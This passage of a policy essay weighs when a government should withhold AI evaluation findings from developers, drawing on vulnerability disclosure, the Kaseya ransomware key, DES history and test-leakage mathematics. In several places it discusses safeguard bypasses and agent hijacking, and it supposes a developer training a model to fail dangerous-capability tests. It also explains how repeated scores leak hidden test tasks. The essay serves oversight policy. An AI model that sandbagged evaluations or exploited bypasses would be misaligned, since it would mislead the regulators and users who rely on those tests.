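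| Safeguard bypass for a hosted model | 0.9 | 5.6 percent | 50 percent | Telling the developer |
| Bare capability score for a hosted model | 0.25 | 20 percent | Close to 100 percent | Telling the developer |
| Any result about an open-weight model after release | 0.02 | None | Any | Withholding, though the answer is misleading |

For a bypass, m is high because a repair reaches all users at once. The break-even rate falls to 5.6 percent, slightly below the lower of the two published rates for software. With r at 50 percent, disclosure would save 90 and secrecy would be worth 10, so b would have to be more than nine times as large to justify withholding the bypass.

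The best objection is that m might be much lower than 0.9. If a model has dozens of bypasses that are equally easy to find, fixing one would barely slow attackers down. With m at 0.1, the break-even rate rises to 50 percent and the case becomes evenly balanced. But if the developer learns how one bypass works, it may be able to fix a whole family of them at once.

A bare score fits the rule less well, because what others get is the ability itself. The value of r is close to 100 percent, since attackers can try the model and open-weight models are likely to catch up within a year. The developer can also do less to prevent harm. Suppose stronger safeguards or a restricted release could prevent half the harm, but only for the six months before an open-weight model could do the same things. Over the whole year, m would then be 0.25, and disclosure would save about 50. If the developer had already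 found the ability in its own tests, m would be close to zero, but b probably would be too.

After an open-weight release, disclosure saves only 4 even if misuse is certain, because the developer can prevent almost none of the harm. The rule therefore always favors withholding in this case, but only because m covers only what the developer can do. A hospital could strengthen its network if it knew what attackers could now do with a free model. There can therefore be good reason to tell the public even when there is little reason to tell the developer. Before the release, the developer could still delay it or hold back the weights, so m might be 0.9, the same as for a hosted bypass.

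The release date matters for hosted models as well, as weekly figures show. A yearly b of 10 is about 0.2 a week. After release, a 50 percent yearly chance of someone else finding a bypass is about 1.3 percent a week, so disclosure would save about 2.4 a week, roughly twelve times the benefit of secrecy. Before release, if only the company and the government's testers can use the model, r may be close to zero and secrecy might be worthwhile for a few weeks. The government would then have to tell the developer early enough for it to finish the repair before release. If a bypass takes three weeks to fix, the company would need to know about it by about the ninth day of a 30-day review.

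### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats r, h and m as known numbers, but officials would have only rough ranges. Using the average of each range can give the wrong answer, because flaws that are easy to find are often in popular software, where they also do the most harm. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be obscure, with r at 2 percent and h at 40, or prominent, with r at 14 percent and h at 360. The averages are 8 percent and 200. With these averages and m at 0.5, the savings from disclosure are 8, which favors secrecy when b is 10. Calculating the savings for each case and then averaging them gives 12.8, which favors disclosure.

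With an evaluation score, there is also a possibility that the danger isn't real. If there is a 40 percent chance that the testers are wrong and the model poses no danger, the expected harm falls by 40 percent. This makes disclosure look less urgent, even though disclosure could expose the mistake.

The rule also treats a gain to an intelligence agency as equal to a loss of the same monetary value to a hospital patient. Many people would give more weight to the patient, who never agreed to the risk and may get nothing from the intelligence. Counting such harm double would lower the break-even rate for the ordinary flaw from 10 to 5 percent, and the findings of both published studies would then support disclosure.

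A company may also find out that a government withheld something from it. If it felt deceived, it could stop submitting its models, and the government would then learn less about later ones. If there were a 10 percent chance of this each year and the loss would be 50, officials should subtract 5 from b, which also halves the break-even rate.

The easiest number to distort is b. Members of the VEP's review board from other departments can check r against published studies and h against the damage from past attacks. But often only the agency that wants to keep the secret knows what the intelligence is worth, and it benefits if the others accept a high figure. If it claimed 20 when the true value was 10, the break-even rate for the ordinary flaw would double to 20 percent, and neither published study would support disclosure.

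## Withholding to keep an intelligence or military advantage

An intelligence agency may want to keep an evaluation result from a developer simply because it wants to use what the testers found. The best argument for letting it do so adapts the case for keeping software flaws secret, and it has four premises:

1. The finding gives the state an ability that others lack.
2. Telling the developer would end that ability.
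3. The ability is worth more than the harm that telling would prevent.
4. The secret will last long enough for the state to benefit.

All four have to be true. An official who was 80 percent sure of each, and treated them as independent, would be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because they aren't really independent: something nobody else can find today is also more likely to stay secret next year.

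### Support and objections

The NSA plausibly has an ability that others lack. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them, and notes that some of its best tools have long been highly classified. If the NSA combined such tools with an unreleased model, it might well get results that nobody else can.

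But the developer has the same model, and its customers soon will too. Secret tools may also matter less than they seem. Mozilla built software to steer AI models and filter their output. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla found previously unknown flaws that took complex reasoning to spot, even with older models such as Claude Opus 4.6. A good method can therefore be an advantage, but Mozilla didn't need classified knowledge to develop one.

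Telling the developer about a weakness would often end an agency's ability to exploit it, because a company that learns of a weakness usually tries to fix it. The exception is an agency that runs its own copy of the model, which keeps its capabilities after the developer changes the public version.

The value of an intelligence advantage is harder to argue about. Defenders of withholding can fairly say that the public sees a biased sample of cases. EternalBlue became famous because thieves published it, while a flaw that helped stop an attack may stay classified for decades. But the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim, and the people who would be harmed by an unpatched flaw have no say in the decision to keep it secret.

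The RAND study shows that some software flaws stay hidden for years, but people search for weaknesses in AI models much more intensively. Google's threat researchers reported in 2026 that criminal and state-backed groups had built an organized system for getting around safeguards and billing limits, with automated sign-ups that exploit free trials. Uren notes that Google didn't make clear how well these techniques work. Still, an agency that withholds a safeguard bypass risks one of these groups finding it.

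The argument for withholding a result depends most on who else can find the same thing. The agency has a real advantage and does little harm by staying silent if nobody else can. When many people can find it, the agency has no lead to protect, and withholding the result does a lot of harm.

### Flaws that a model finds during a test

The argument for withholding is strongest for software flaws. Suppose an NSA test of a new model turns up a flaw in a program that runs a hostile army's radios and that almost no American uses. American forces could use the flaw to listen in until someone patched it. Few outsiders could get a copy of the program to search for the flaw, and few Americans would be harmed if one found it.

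The AI developer also has little need to know about the flaw, because it didn't write the radio program and can't repair it. If the developer were told, one more organization might leak the flaw or report it to the program's maker.

Withholding a flaw from the developer may not preserve the advantage, because the developer could find it by running its own model on the same program. This is a serious problem for flaws in popular open-source software, which many people already search with AI models. Withholding is much more likely to work when the flaw took classified methods to find and the program is hard to obtain.

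A single test may also find hundreds of software flaws, and the government needs a reason to withhold each one. If ten of 300 flaws are valuable, that doesn't justify withholding the other 290. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) already exists to decide which flaws to keep secret, so the best case for withholding anything from an AI developer is one in which the software's maker has more at stake than the AI developer.

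### Safeguard bypasses

A method of bypassing a model's safeguards is of little use to an intelligence agency, because developers already give government testers versions with reduced safeguards, which will provide the forbidden help without a bypass.

Some weaknesses are more valuable to a spy agency because they work against other people's AI systems. If a foreign official lets an AI agent read the ministry's mail, a spy agency that can take control of the agent can read the mail too. CAISI found roughly this kind of flaw in ChatGPT Agent. A spy agency that found the same flaws would have had a reason not to tell OpenAI, but keeping them secret would have left every American who used the product exposed.

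A bypass would also be hard to keep secret, because the developer of a hosted model might notice any use of it. Rather than use the bypass itself, an agency might want to leave it open so it can watch foreign hackers use it, as it might with a software flaw. But the developer holds the records of who sent what to the model, so the agency would have to tell at least a few of the developer's employees about the bypass.

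Uren recommends that the government bring AI companies together to study how attackers get around safeguards and to develop countermeasures, which is nearly the opposite of withholding. He worries that companies would otherwise describe their safeguards as strong while pushing out models to earn revenue.

### Capability scores

The argument for withholding is weakest when the result is only a score, because a score doesn't give the state any ability. If a model can break into a well-defended network, the NSA can use it to do so whether or not the developer knows. The agency might benefit from knowing about the ability a few months before its rivals, but it could tell the developer and still keep that lead, as long as the developer didn't publish the result.

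A developer that sees an alarming score might delay or restrict the model. An official could object that American spies would then lose a useful tool, but they would lose it only if their agency had no copy of its own. The official would also be treating a sensible precaution as a drawback, even though the purpose of testing is to prevent harm.

A better objection is that a score can reveal how good the agency's methods are. If a model scores 30 percent on the developer's own tests and the NSA reports 80 percent, the developer learns that the agency has a much better way of drawing out the ability. That could be worth hiding, particularly if the same technique works on foreign models. But the agency could report that the model is above some level of danger without giving the exact score or explaining how it tested the model.

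### The Kaseya key

In 2021 the FBI withheld something useful from a software company to keep an advantage, and enough is known about the case to test the reasoning. On July 2, a Russia-based gang called REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, a Florida company whose software other firms use to manage computers. It locked the victims' files and demanded payment. The attack affected between 800 and 1,500 businesses, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021). REvil offered a master key for $70 million, according to CPO Magazine.

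The FBI already had the key, or got it soon afterward, by breaking into the gang's servers. It withheld the key because it was planning an operation against REvil and didn't want to alert the gang. REvil shut down on July 13, before the FBI could act. According to CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*, the bureau gave Kaseya the key on July 21, eight days after the shutdown and 19 days after the attack.

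The delay was expensive for some victims. At JustTech, a company that managed other firms' computers, staff worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month to restore clients' systems. Analysts thought an earlier release would have saved victims millions of dollars. But a government assessment found the damage less severe than officials had first feared, and many victims restored their files from backups.

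Bryan Vorndran, who led the FBI's cyber division, defended the decision at the House Oversight Committee's November 2021 hearing, *Cracking Down on Ransomware*. He compared it to choosing a slow treatment that cures a disease over a quick one that doesn't. Representative James Comer asked whether the FBI had estimated what the delay would cost the victims, and Vorndran said he wasn't prepared to answer. If the bureau made no estimate, it had no basis for judging that the operation was worth the harm to victims.

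Earlier in the same hearing, Vorndran had urged Congress to make companies report attacks to the FBI immediately. He said the help the bureau could offer within 24 hours might decide whether a business survived, which makes 19 days a long time to wait.

He also said that the FBI needed time to test the tool, because criminals had written it and it might contain hidden ways into victims' computers. That was a reasonable worry about running the gang's tool, but the victims could have used the key without it. CPO Magazine reported that the security company Emsisoft built its own working tool in about ten minutes once it had the key.

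Other agencies had a chance to object. Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, took office after the decision, but he told the committee that the record showed a well-discussed consensus. Agencies can evidently agree on a delay even if no one can say publicly what harm it did.

The best evidence in the FBI's favor is that the secret access to the servers later proved valuable. In September, gang members restored their systems from backups without realizing that law enforcement already controlled some of those systems. A multi-country operation forced REvil offline in October, according to Arab News' *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021).

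But by then Kaseya had had the key for three months, and its release hadn't ruined the access. CRN reported that REvil thought one of its own coders had accidentally released a universal key by clicking on the wrong thing. This counts against the assumption that sharing the key would have ended the FBI's advantage. The gang might have drawn a different conclusion, though, if victims had recovered their files in the first week, while it was still negotiating with them.

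In such a case, officials should count only the benefit that secrecy adds. Suppose a successful operation is worth 100 units, and its chance of success is 60 percent if the government keeps the key and 40 percent if it releases the key. Secrecy is then worth 20 units. An official who credits secrecy with the full 100 will accept five times as much harm to the victims as secrecy justifies.

The Kaseya case also shows that a secret can stop being useful even while it stays secret. The gang never discovered that the FBI had the key, but it disappeared, and the bureau had no one left to use the key against. An agency that kept quiet about a weakness in an AI product could lose its advantage in the same way if its targets switched to another product.

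### Who gains and who pays

Intelligence agencies and the military gain most from withholding and bear little of the harm. If criminals use a safeguard bypass that the NSA kept to itself, the losses fall on victims such as hospitals and banks. The agency would suffer mainly if developers found out and stopped giving it their models.

The police can gain from withholding in similar ways, but they depend more on the people it might harm. Vorndran told the committee that, at best, the FBI saw about 20 percent of computer intrusions in the country. A company that suspects the bureau of withholding a remedy has less reason to report an attack to it.

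Large developers lose when the government hides a weakness in their models, but they have advantages that can offset the loss. Their cleared employees can attend classified briefings, and they talk to officials often enough that they may pick up a warning. They can also benefit commercially. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs fear the 2026 testing framework will steer customers toward closed models that look government-approved.

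Smaller developers usually have neither staff with security clearances nor contacts in government. Critics of the invitation-only briefing on the framework told Nolan that the federal government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that a company could decline to hand over its model but couldn't see or contest the classified test behind the NSA's label.

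These complaints are about secret rules, and none of the firms has shown that the government withheld a result from it. But the two problems are related, because a company that doesn't know what the government tests for can't guess what officials may have found or know what to ask. Being left out also has some advantage, since companies that release open-weight models face fewer obstacles as they try to catch up.

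Users bear the risk of a weakness they don't know about, so they can't switch products or take precautions against it. Most of them get nothing directly from the intelligence.

Withholding affects hostile governments and foreign AI companies differently. A hostile government loses if American spies can get into the AI agents its officials use, but gains if its own hackers find the same weakness and use it on Americans. Foreign AI companies could gain in either case, because a Chinese or French model would look safer to customers abroad if they came to believe that the NSA kept weaknesses in American models for its own use.

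### The NSA's double mission

The NSA has to break into foreign systems and protect American ones, and its staff often study the same mathematics and the same programs for both purposes. Combining the two jobs helps with defense, because people who attack systems for a living know which defenses fail, and an agency that watches foreign hackers can warn their targets. But it also leaves one director to decide whether to exploit a weakness or have it fixed.

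This conflict dates back at least to the 1970s, when IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted to protect unclassified data. The designers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built theirs to resist it. IBM researcher Don Coppersmith explained in 1994 that IBM kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA, partly because publishing it would have weakened the US lead in cryptography. The NSA also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, although a shorter key makes a cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

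The public standard thus had protection against a little-known attack, but designers of other ciphers received no warning. The secret lasted about 16 years, until the academic researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. An agency today could hardly count on keeping a similar discovery secret for that long.

In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive side a separate agency. The NSA instead announced in 2016 that it would merge its defensive and intelligence-gathering operations, expecting them to work better together. In 2019 it set up a cybersecurity directorate, which gave defense more prominence but kept both missions under one director.

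AI testing adds to the NSA's influence over what companies learn. In May 2026, Uren reported that the national cyber director had proposed a center for evaluating models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should take part in the testing but not control it, since the risks go far beyond hacking and the NSA has no special expertise in biological or chemical weapons. Another reason to divide the work is that the NSA can't be sure of keeping a finding to itself if another agency also tests the model.

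### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In late 2026 the companies held a secret that the government wanted to limit. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

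On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. As part of its defensive mission, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.

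The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to limit later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused.

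Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered with a joint statement on December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, and they defended testing models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

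The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reported that on December 8 the NSA denied slowing down technology and said it was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies. This denial does not rule out that the NSA had asked for a pause in one field.

The argument for preserving an advantage is weak here. The developers had made the findings themselves, so nobody could withhold the findings from them. At least two companies had found weaknesses, so the government had no exclusive ability to protect. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but two discoveries within months suggest that other capable labs could soon make similar ones.

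Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that some discoveries need careful disclosure. But she distinguished publishing a discovery cautiously from preventing the discovery. She argued that mathematical results won't stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

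The best reply to her is that a pause could give defenders more time to replace the world's encryption, which will take years, because spies can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out yet. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and local governments will surely take longer. The value of a pause depends on how far ahead American labs are, which no public evidence settles. If they are a year ahead of everyone else, a pause of a few months might protect a lot of people, but if they are only a few months ahead, it mostly leaves defenders knowing less about what is coming.

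Goldwasser's distinction also allows a compromise. The government could tell everyone to switch to post-quantum encryption while it and the labs kept the methods for breaking the old kind secret. A bank, for example, can make the switch without learning those methods. This is rarely possible with software flaws, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

The reported plan for a small team is harder to judge. It would lower the risk of theft and also let the NSA learn of each new weakness before almost anyone else. The agency could use that knowledge to warn Americans sooner or to read foreign messages until the targets changed their encryption, though nothing public shows that it intended the second use.

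## Withholding to protect classified knowledge and the tests themselves

A government that has no plan to exploit a finding may still want to keep it from the developer. The developer might train its model on the test, the result might contain weapons secrets, or news of it might reach rival companies and countries. These worries are reasonable, but each usually applies to only part of a result, and the government can often share the rest.

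### How a developer can train toward a test

The simplest way to spoil a test is to train the model on the answers. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes the test tasks, the model may memorize the solutions. A developer can also deliberately train a model on the tasks, or write training exercises that closely resemble them.

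Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect. Suppose engineers build 20 versions, run the test on each and keep the one with the best score. Although they haven't trained any version on the tasks, the best score is partly due to luck on those particular tasks.

Public hacking tests quickly stop being useful. Armadin, a security company that sells a competing kind of testing, told Axios that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). The agents may well have become better hackers, but a test that every model passes can't show which models are dangerous.

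A developer may also prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a high hacking score leads to a 30-day review or a restricted release, a developer that had the test tasks could train its model to fail them, even though the model could still break into other networks. The government would then rely on a misleading score and allow the release of a dangerous model.

When CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found the kind of gap that hidden tests can expose. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. For example, it nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a public science test (90 percent against 91) but trailed it 44 percent to 60 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

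CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But the gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests. The company may have reported the subjects its model was best at, and V4 Pro also trailed on a hacking test that CAISI built from a university's existing challenges.

### Hiding the tasks but not the score

The risk that developers will train toward a test is a good reason to hide its tasks but not its scores, because a score alone gives them nothing to train on. In a testing program that NIST (2026) launched in July, companies submit models, NIST runs them on data that nobody outside the agency can see, and it posts each score next to the model's name. The first three tests cover quantum devices, genomics and video. None of them measures a dangerous ability, but the same arrangement would work for a test that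 did.

CAISI already keeps some of its tests for dangerous abilities private. It published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro without releasing PortBench, and its assessment of Kimi K3 also used public and private benchmarks.

Outsiders still can't tell whether companies receive their scores on the classified tests. The White House declined to release key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

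### What repeated scores give away

Many scores together can reveal a lot about the tasks, even though each one reveals very little. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant in a machine learning competition could exploit this. Suppose a secret test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who can't read them submits 100 sheets of random answers. About half the sheets will score 50 or better by luck. The contestant keeps those sheets and, for each question, submits the answer that appears on most of them.

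Each sheet the contestant kept is right slightly more than half the time, so their majority answer is right even more often. The combined sheet would score about 70 percent, but on 100 new questions it would score only about 50 percent.

The false gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of scores the organizer gives out and n is the number of questions. Giving out four times as many scores therefore roughly doubles the gain, and using four times as many questions roughly halves it.

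The same thing can happen to an honest researcher. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a researcher who used the same hidden data both to choose the variables for a prediction and then to check the prediction. The data were pure noise, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50 percent, but the measured accuracy was over 63 percent.

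They proposed a remedy called Thresholdout. The researcher works freely on one set of data, and a program holds the other. When the researcher asks about a result, the program compares the figures from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the figure the researcher already had. If they disagree, it returns the figure from the hidden set with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether.

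An agency could treat a developer's own tests in much the same way. Suppose the developer reports that its model succeeds at 30 percent of some kind of attack. If the agency's hidden test gives a similar figure, the agency just confirms the developer's. If the hidden test gives 80 percent, the agency gives the developer a slightly blurred correction. The developer would then learn when its own tests were misleading it. The mathematical guarantee holds wherever the developer's figure comes from, but only if the agency's hidden tasks are a random sample of the kind of attack in question, so a few hand-built tasks wouldn't qualify.

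Blum and Hardt propose a simpler remedy, the Ladder. The organizer picks a step, say five percentage points. A submission gets a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than five points, and the organizer rounds that score to the nearest five. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best. A score can climb by five points only about 20 times, so a contestant who submits 1,000 versions sees at most about 20 different scores.

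With a well-chosen step, the error in the best score shown is, with high probability, at most a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's expression grows very slowly as people submit more versions. For a test with 4,000 questions, ignoring constants, it rises only from 0.15 to 0.16 when the number of submissions goes from 100 to 1,600, whereas √(k/n) rises from 0.16 to 0.63. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

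The Ladder is less suited to dangerous capabilities. An agency that reported only new highs in hacking ability would warn a developer whose model had become more dangerous. Because the developer couldn't see whether its score had dropped, the reports wouldn't help it hide an ability, but they also wouldn't help a developer that had honestly tried to make its model less dangerous.

The simplest option is to tell the developer only whether its model is above the threshold. Dwork and colleagues show that if a tester has given out b bits of information about a test, the chance that the next result is misleading grows by a factor of at most 2^b. A yes-or-no answer is one bit. If a test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misleading the government about a model, then after five such answers the chance would be at most 32 in 1,000. Five scores in whole percentages contain about 33 bits, which puts the formula's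 upper limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Why leakage rarely justifies hiding the score

These are worst cases, and people in real competitions seem to do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, and found little sign that teams had fitted their entries to the hidden data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little overfitting of this kind in more than 100 Kaggle contests. But Kaggle picks winners using separate data, so contestants had little reason to manipulate their public scores. A developer hoping to get under a government threshold might try harder to manipulate its results.

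A government can remove that temptation by splitting its test tasks into two sets, as Kaggle does. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 of the 12,000 hidden items produced the scores that teams saw during the contest, and the other 8,400 determined the final ranking. An agency could likewise give developers feedback from one set and apply its threshold to the other. What a developer learned from the first set would not raise its score on the second unless its model had really changed.

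Building the second set costs money, and while it is easy to do for thousands of short questions, it is hard for a realistic corporate network. The mathematical guarantees also assume many separate items, so they offer little protection to a test that consists of one network. The agency has to keep that network secret and perhaps limit how often it reports a score. But an agency that tests a model only a few times before release reveals very little each time, so protecting the test is a weak reason to withhold the result, though a strong reason to withhold the tasks.

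### Nuclear secrets

Tests of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge raise a different problem, because the questions themselves may contain secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons or making their fuel is restricted as soon as anyone works it out, even outside the government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research.

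The law is so strict because this knowledge doesn't go out of date. A bomb design that worked in 1950 still works, and nobody can patch it the way a developer patches a software flaw.

Even telling a company that its model had correctly answered a question about bomb design would confirm a secret, although the model had produced the answer itself. A detailed score sheet would do this for every question, so an agency has good reason to withhold it from anyone without a clearance, including the company's engineers.

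The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic found a way to avoid this problem. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that on August 21, 2025, the two announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

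According to Anthropic, after a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about making a nuclear weapon instead of, say, nuclear medicine or energy policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

They then had to check the classifier, but the NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this several times.

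The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as nearly 4 percent. In real use, where almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless, that rate could produce many false alarms.

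When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running.

Anthropic got a safeguard without learning the secrets behind it, and it offered to share the approach with other AI companies through an industry group. But the company can't tell whether the list leaves anything out, so it depends on the NNSA to notice when the classifier needs updating.

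The method will probably also work less well for hacking. Few customers need help with bomb design, so blocking it affects few of them. But attacking a network looks much like testing its defenses, and a list of signs that separated the two might reveal what the government knows about foreign hackers.

### A protection that nobody explained

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with the NSA's involvement in the 1970s, is an older case of a protection whose reasons were kept secret. IBM and the NSA kept quiet about an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key. Much of DES's defense against this attack came from eight tables, called S-boxes, that scramble the message in each of 16 rounds.

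The defense worked. Coppersmith calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the attack needs more than 10^15 bytes (a million gigabytes) of text chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key, far more than an attacker could hope to get.

Biham and Shamir wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the many ciphers outside designers had built since DES rested on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments". Almost any change to the DES tables, even reordering them, made the cipher weaker, so an engineer who tried to improve DES without knowing why a protection was there could easily break that protection.

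The secrecy also damaged trust. Nobody would explain the design of the tables, and the key seemed too short, so many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. IBM had first submitted a 112-bit key, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. According to an account on SolarSPELL, a digital library, the NSA argued for 48 bits rather than 64, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 made the search 256 times easier.

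The critics were wrong about the tables, but the key was too short, as they had argued. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a DES key in under three days. For most of the years before that, outsiders couldn't tell which change protected them and which made the NSA's work easier, so they distrusted both.

An AI developer would have the same doubt if the NSA told it to install a filter and refused to say why. Most of this doubt did not arise with the nuclear classifier, because Anthropic received the list of signs, wrote the classifier itself and could see which conversations it flagged.

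### Leaks and racing

The third worry is that a result could show rivals what is possible. Mark and Scher describe a measurement from around 1940 which showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The physicists who knew of it agreed not to publish. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and switched from graphite to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. If that one result had leaked, the German program might have gone differently.

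This is a good argument for secrecy, but the Americans kept the result out of the journals to withhold it from their rivals, and still shared it with the people who needed it to build American reactors. To justify withholding a result from an AI developer, a government has to show that the developer would leak or misuse it.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the annual risk is about 0.5 percent with five officials and nearly 5 percent once 45 company employees know as well. But the company already holds the model, which is far more valuable to a thief than a test score. A foreign spy with access to the company's files would probably take the model and run the tests themselves.

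The developer also already knows a great deal from its own tests. It often announces the results, and in the United States the government could hardly stop it from doing so. Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would count as a prior restraint on speech, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Withholding the government's score protects very little when the developer has already found the capability.

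Withholding the score could matter when the government has found something that the developer missed. A company that learned its model was far better at hacking than expected might boast about it or train the next model to be better still, and competitors might hurry to catch up. Governments could reduce the risk of boasting by making confidentiality a condition of receiving the result, but they could not stop the result from encouraging the company. However, an unexpectedly dangerous ability is also what a developer most needs to know about before it releases a model.

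Any advantage from withholding results is temporary, since CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about eight months. The elicitation method is worth hiding for longer than the score, because a rival could use it to get the same result sooner.

### Ways to tell the developer part of the result

A government that has one of these three worries can choose among several compromises.

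The agency can give the developer the score without the tasks. This protects the test and works for most findings about hacking. If the exact score would reveal how good the agency's methods are, the agency can give a broad range or say only whether the model crossed the threshold. The developer will know it has a problem but may not know where to look, so the agency should at least name the kind of task on which the model did well. An engineer learns much more from "breaking into industrial control systems" than from "above the threshold", and the description doesn't reveal any of the tasks.

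A second compromise is to give the developer a fix without explaining the reason for it, as the NNSA did. This suits secrets that will stay dangerous for decades, but it works only if somebody can write a fix that doesn't reveal the secret. The history of DES suggests that the agency should also tell the developer which parts of the fix it mustn't change without asking, and should test the fix again on each new version of the model.

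The government can also share results only with employees who have security clearances. This doesn't help much if those employees work in the company's Washington office and can't tell the engineers anything. IBM's case went better because the NSA gave a clearance to Walter Tuchman, who led the work on the cipher, and worked on it with him. He could change the design himself without explaining everything to his colleagues. An AI company would need somebody similar, such as the head of the team that trains its safeguards. If a company has no cleared staff, the government would have to start the clearance process well before it had anything to share, because getting a clearance can take months.

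Finally, the government can withhold the result from the developer until a set date. The developer then gets it unless officials make a new case for keeping it secret. Without a date, a short delay can easily become permanent, because the secrecy continues until someone decides to end it.

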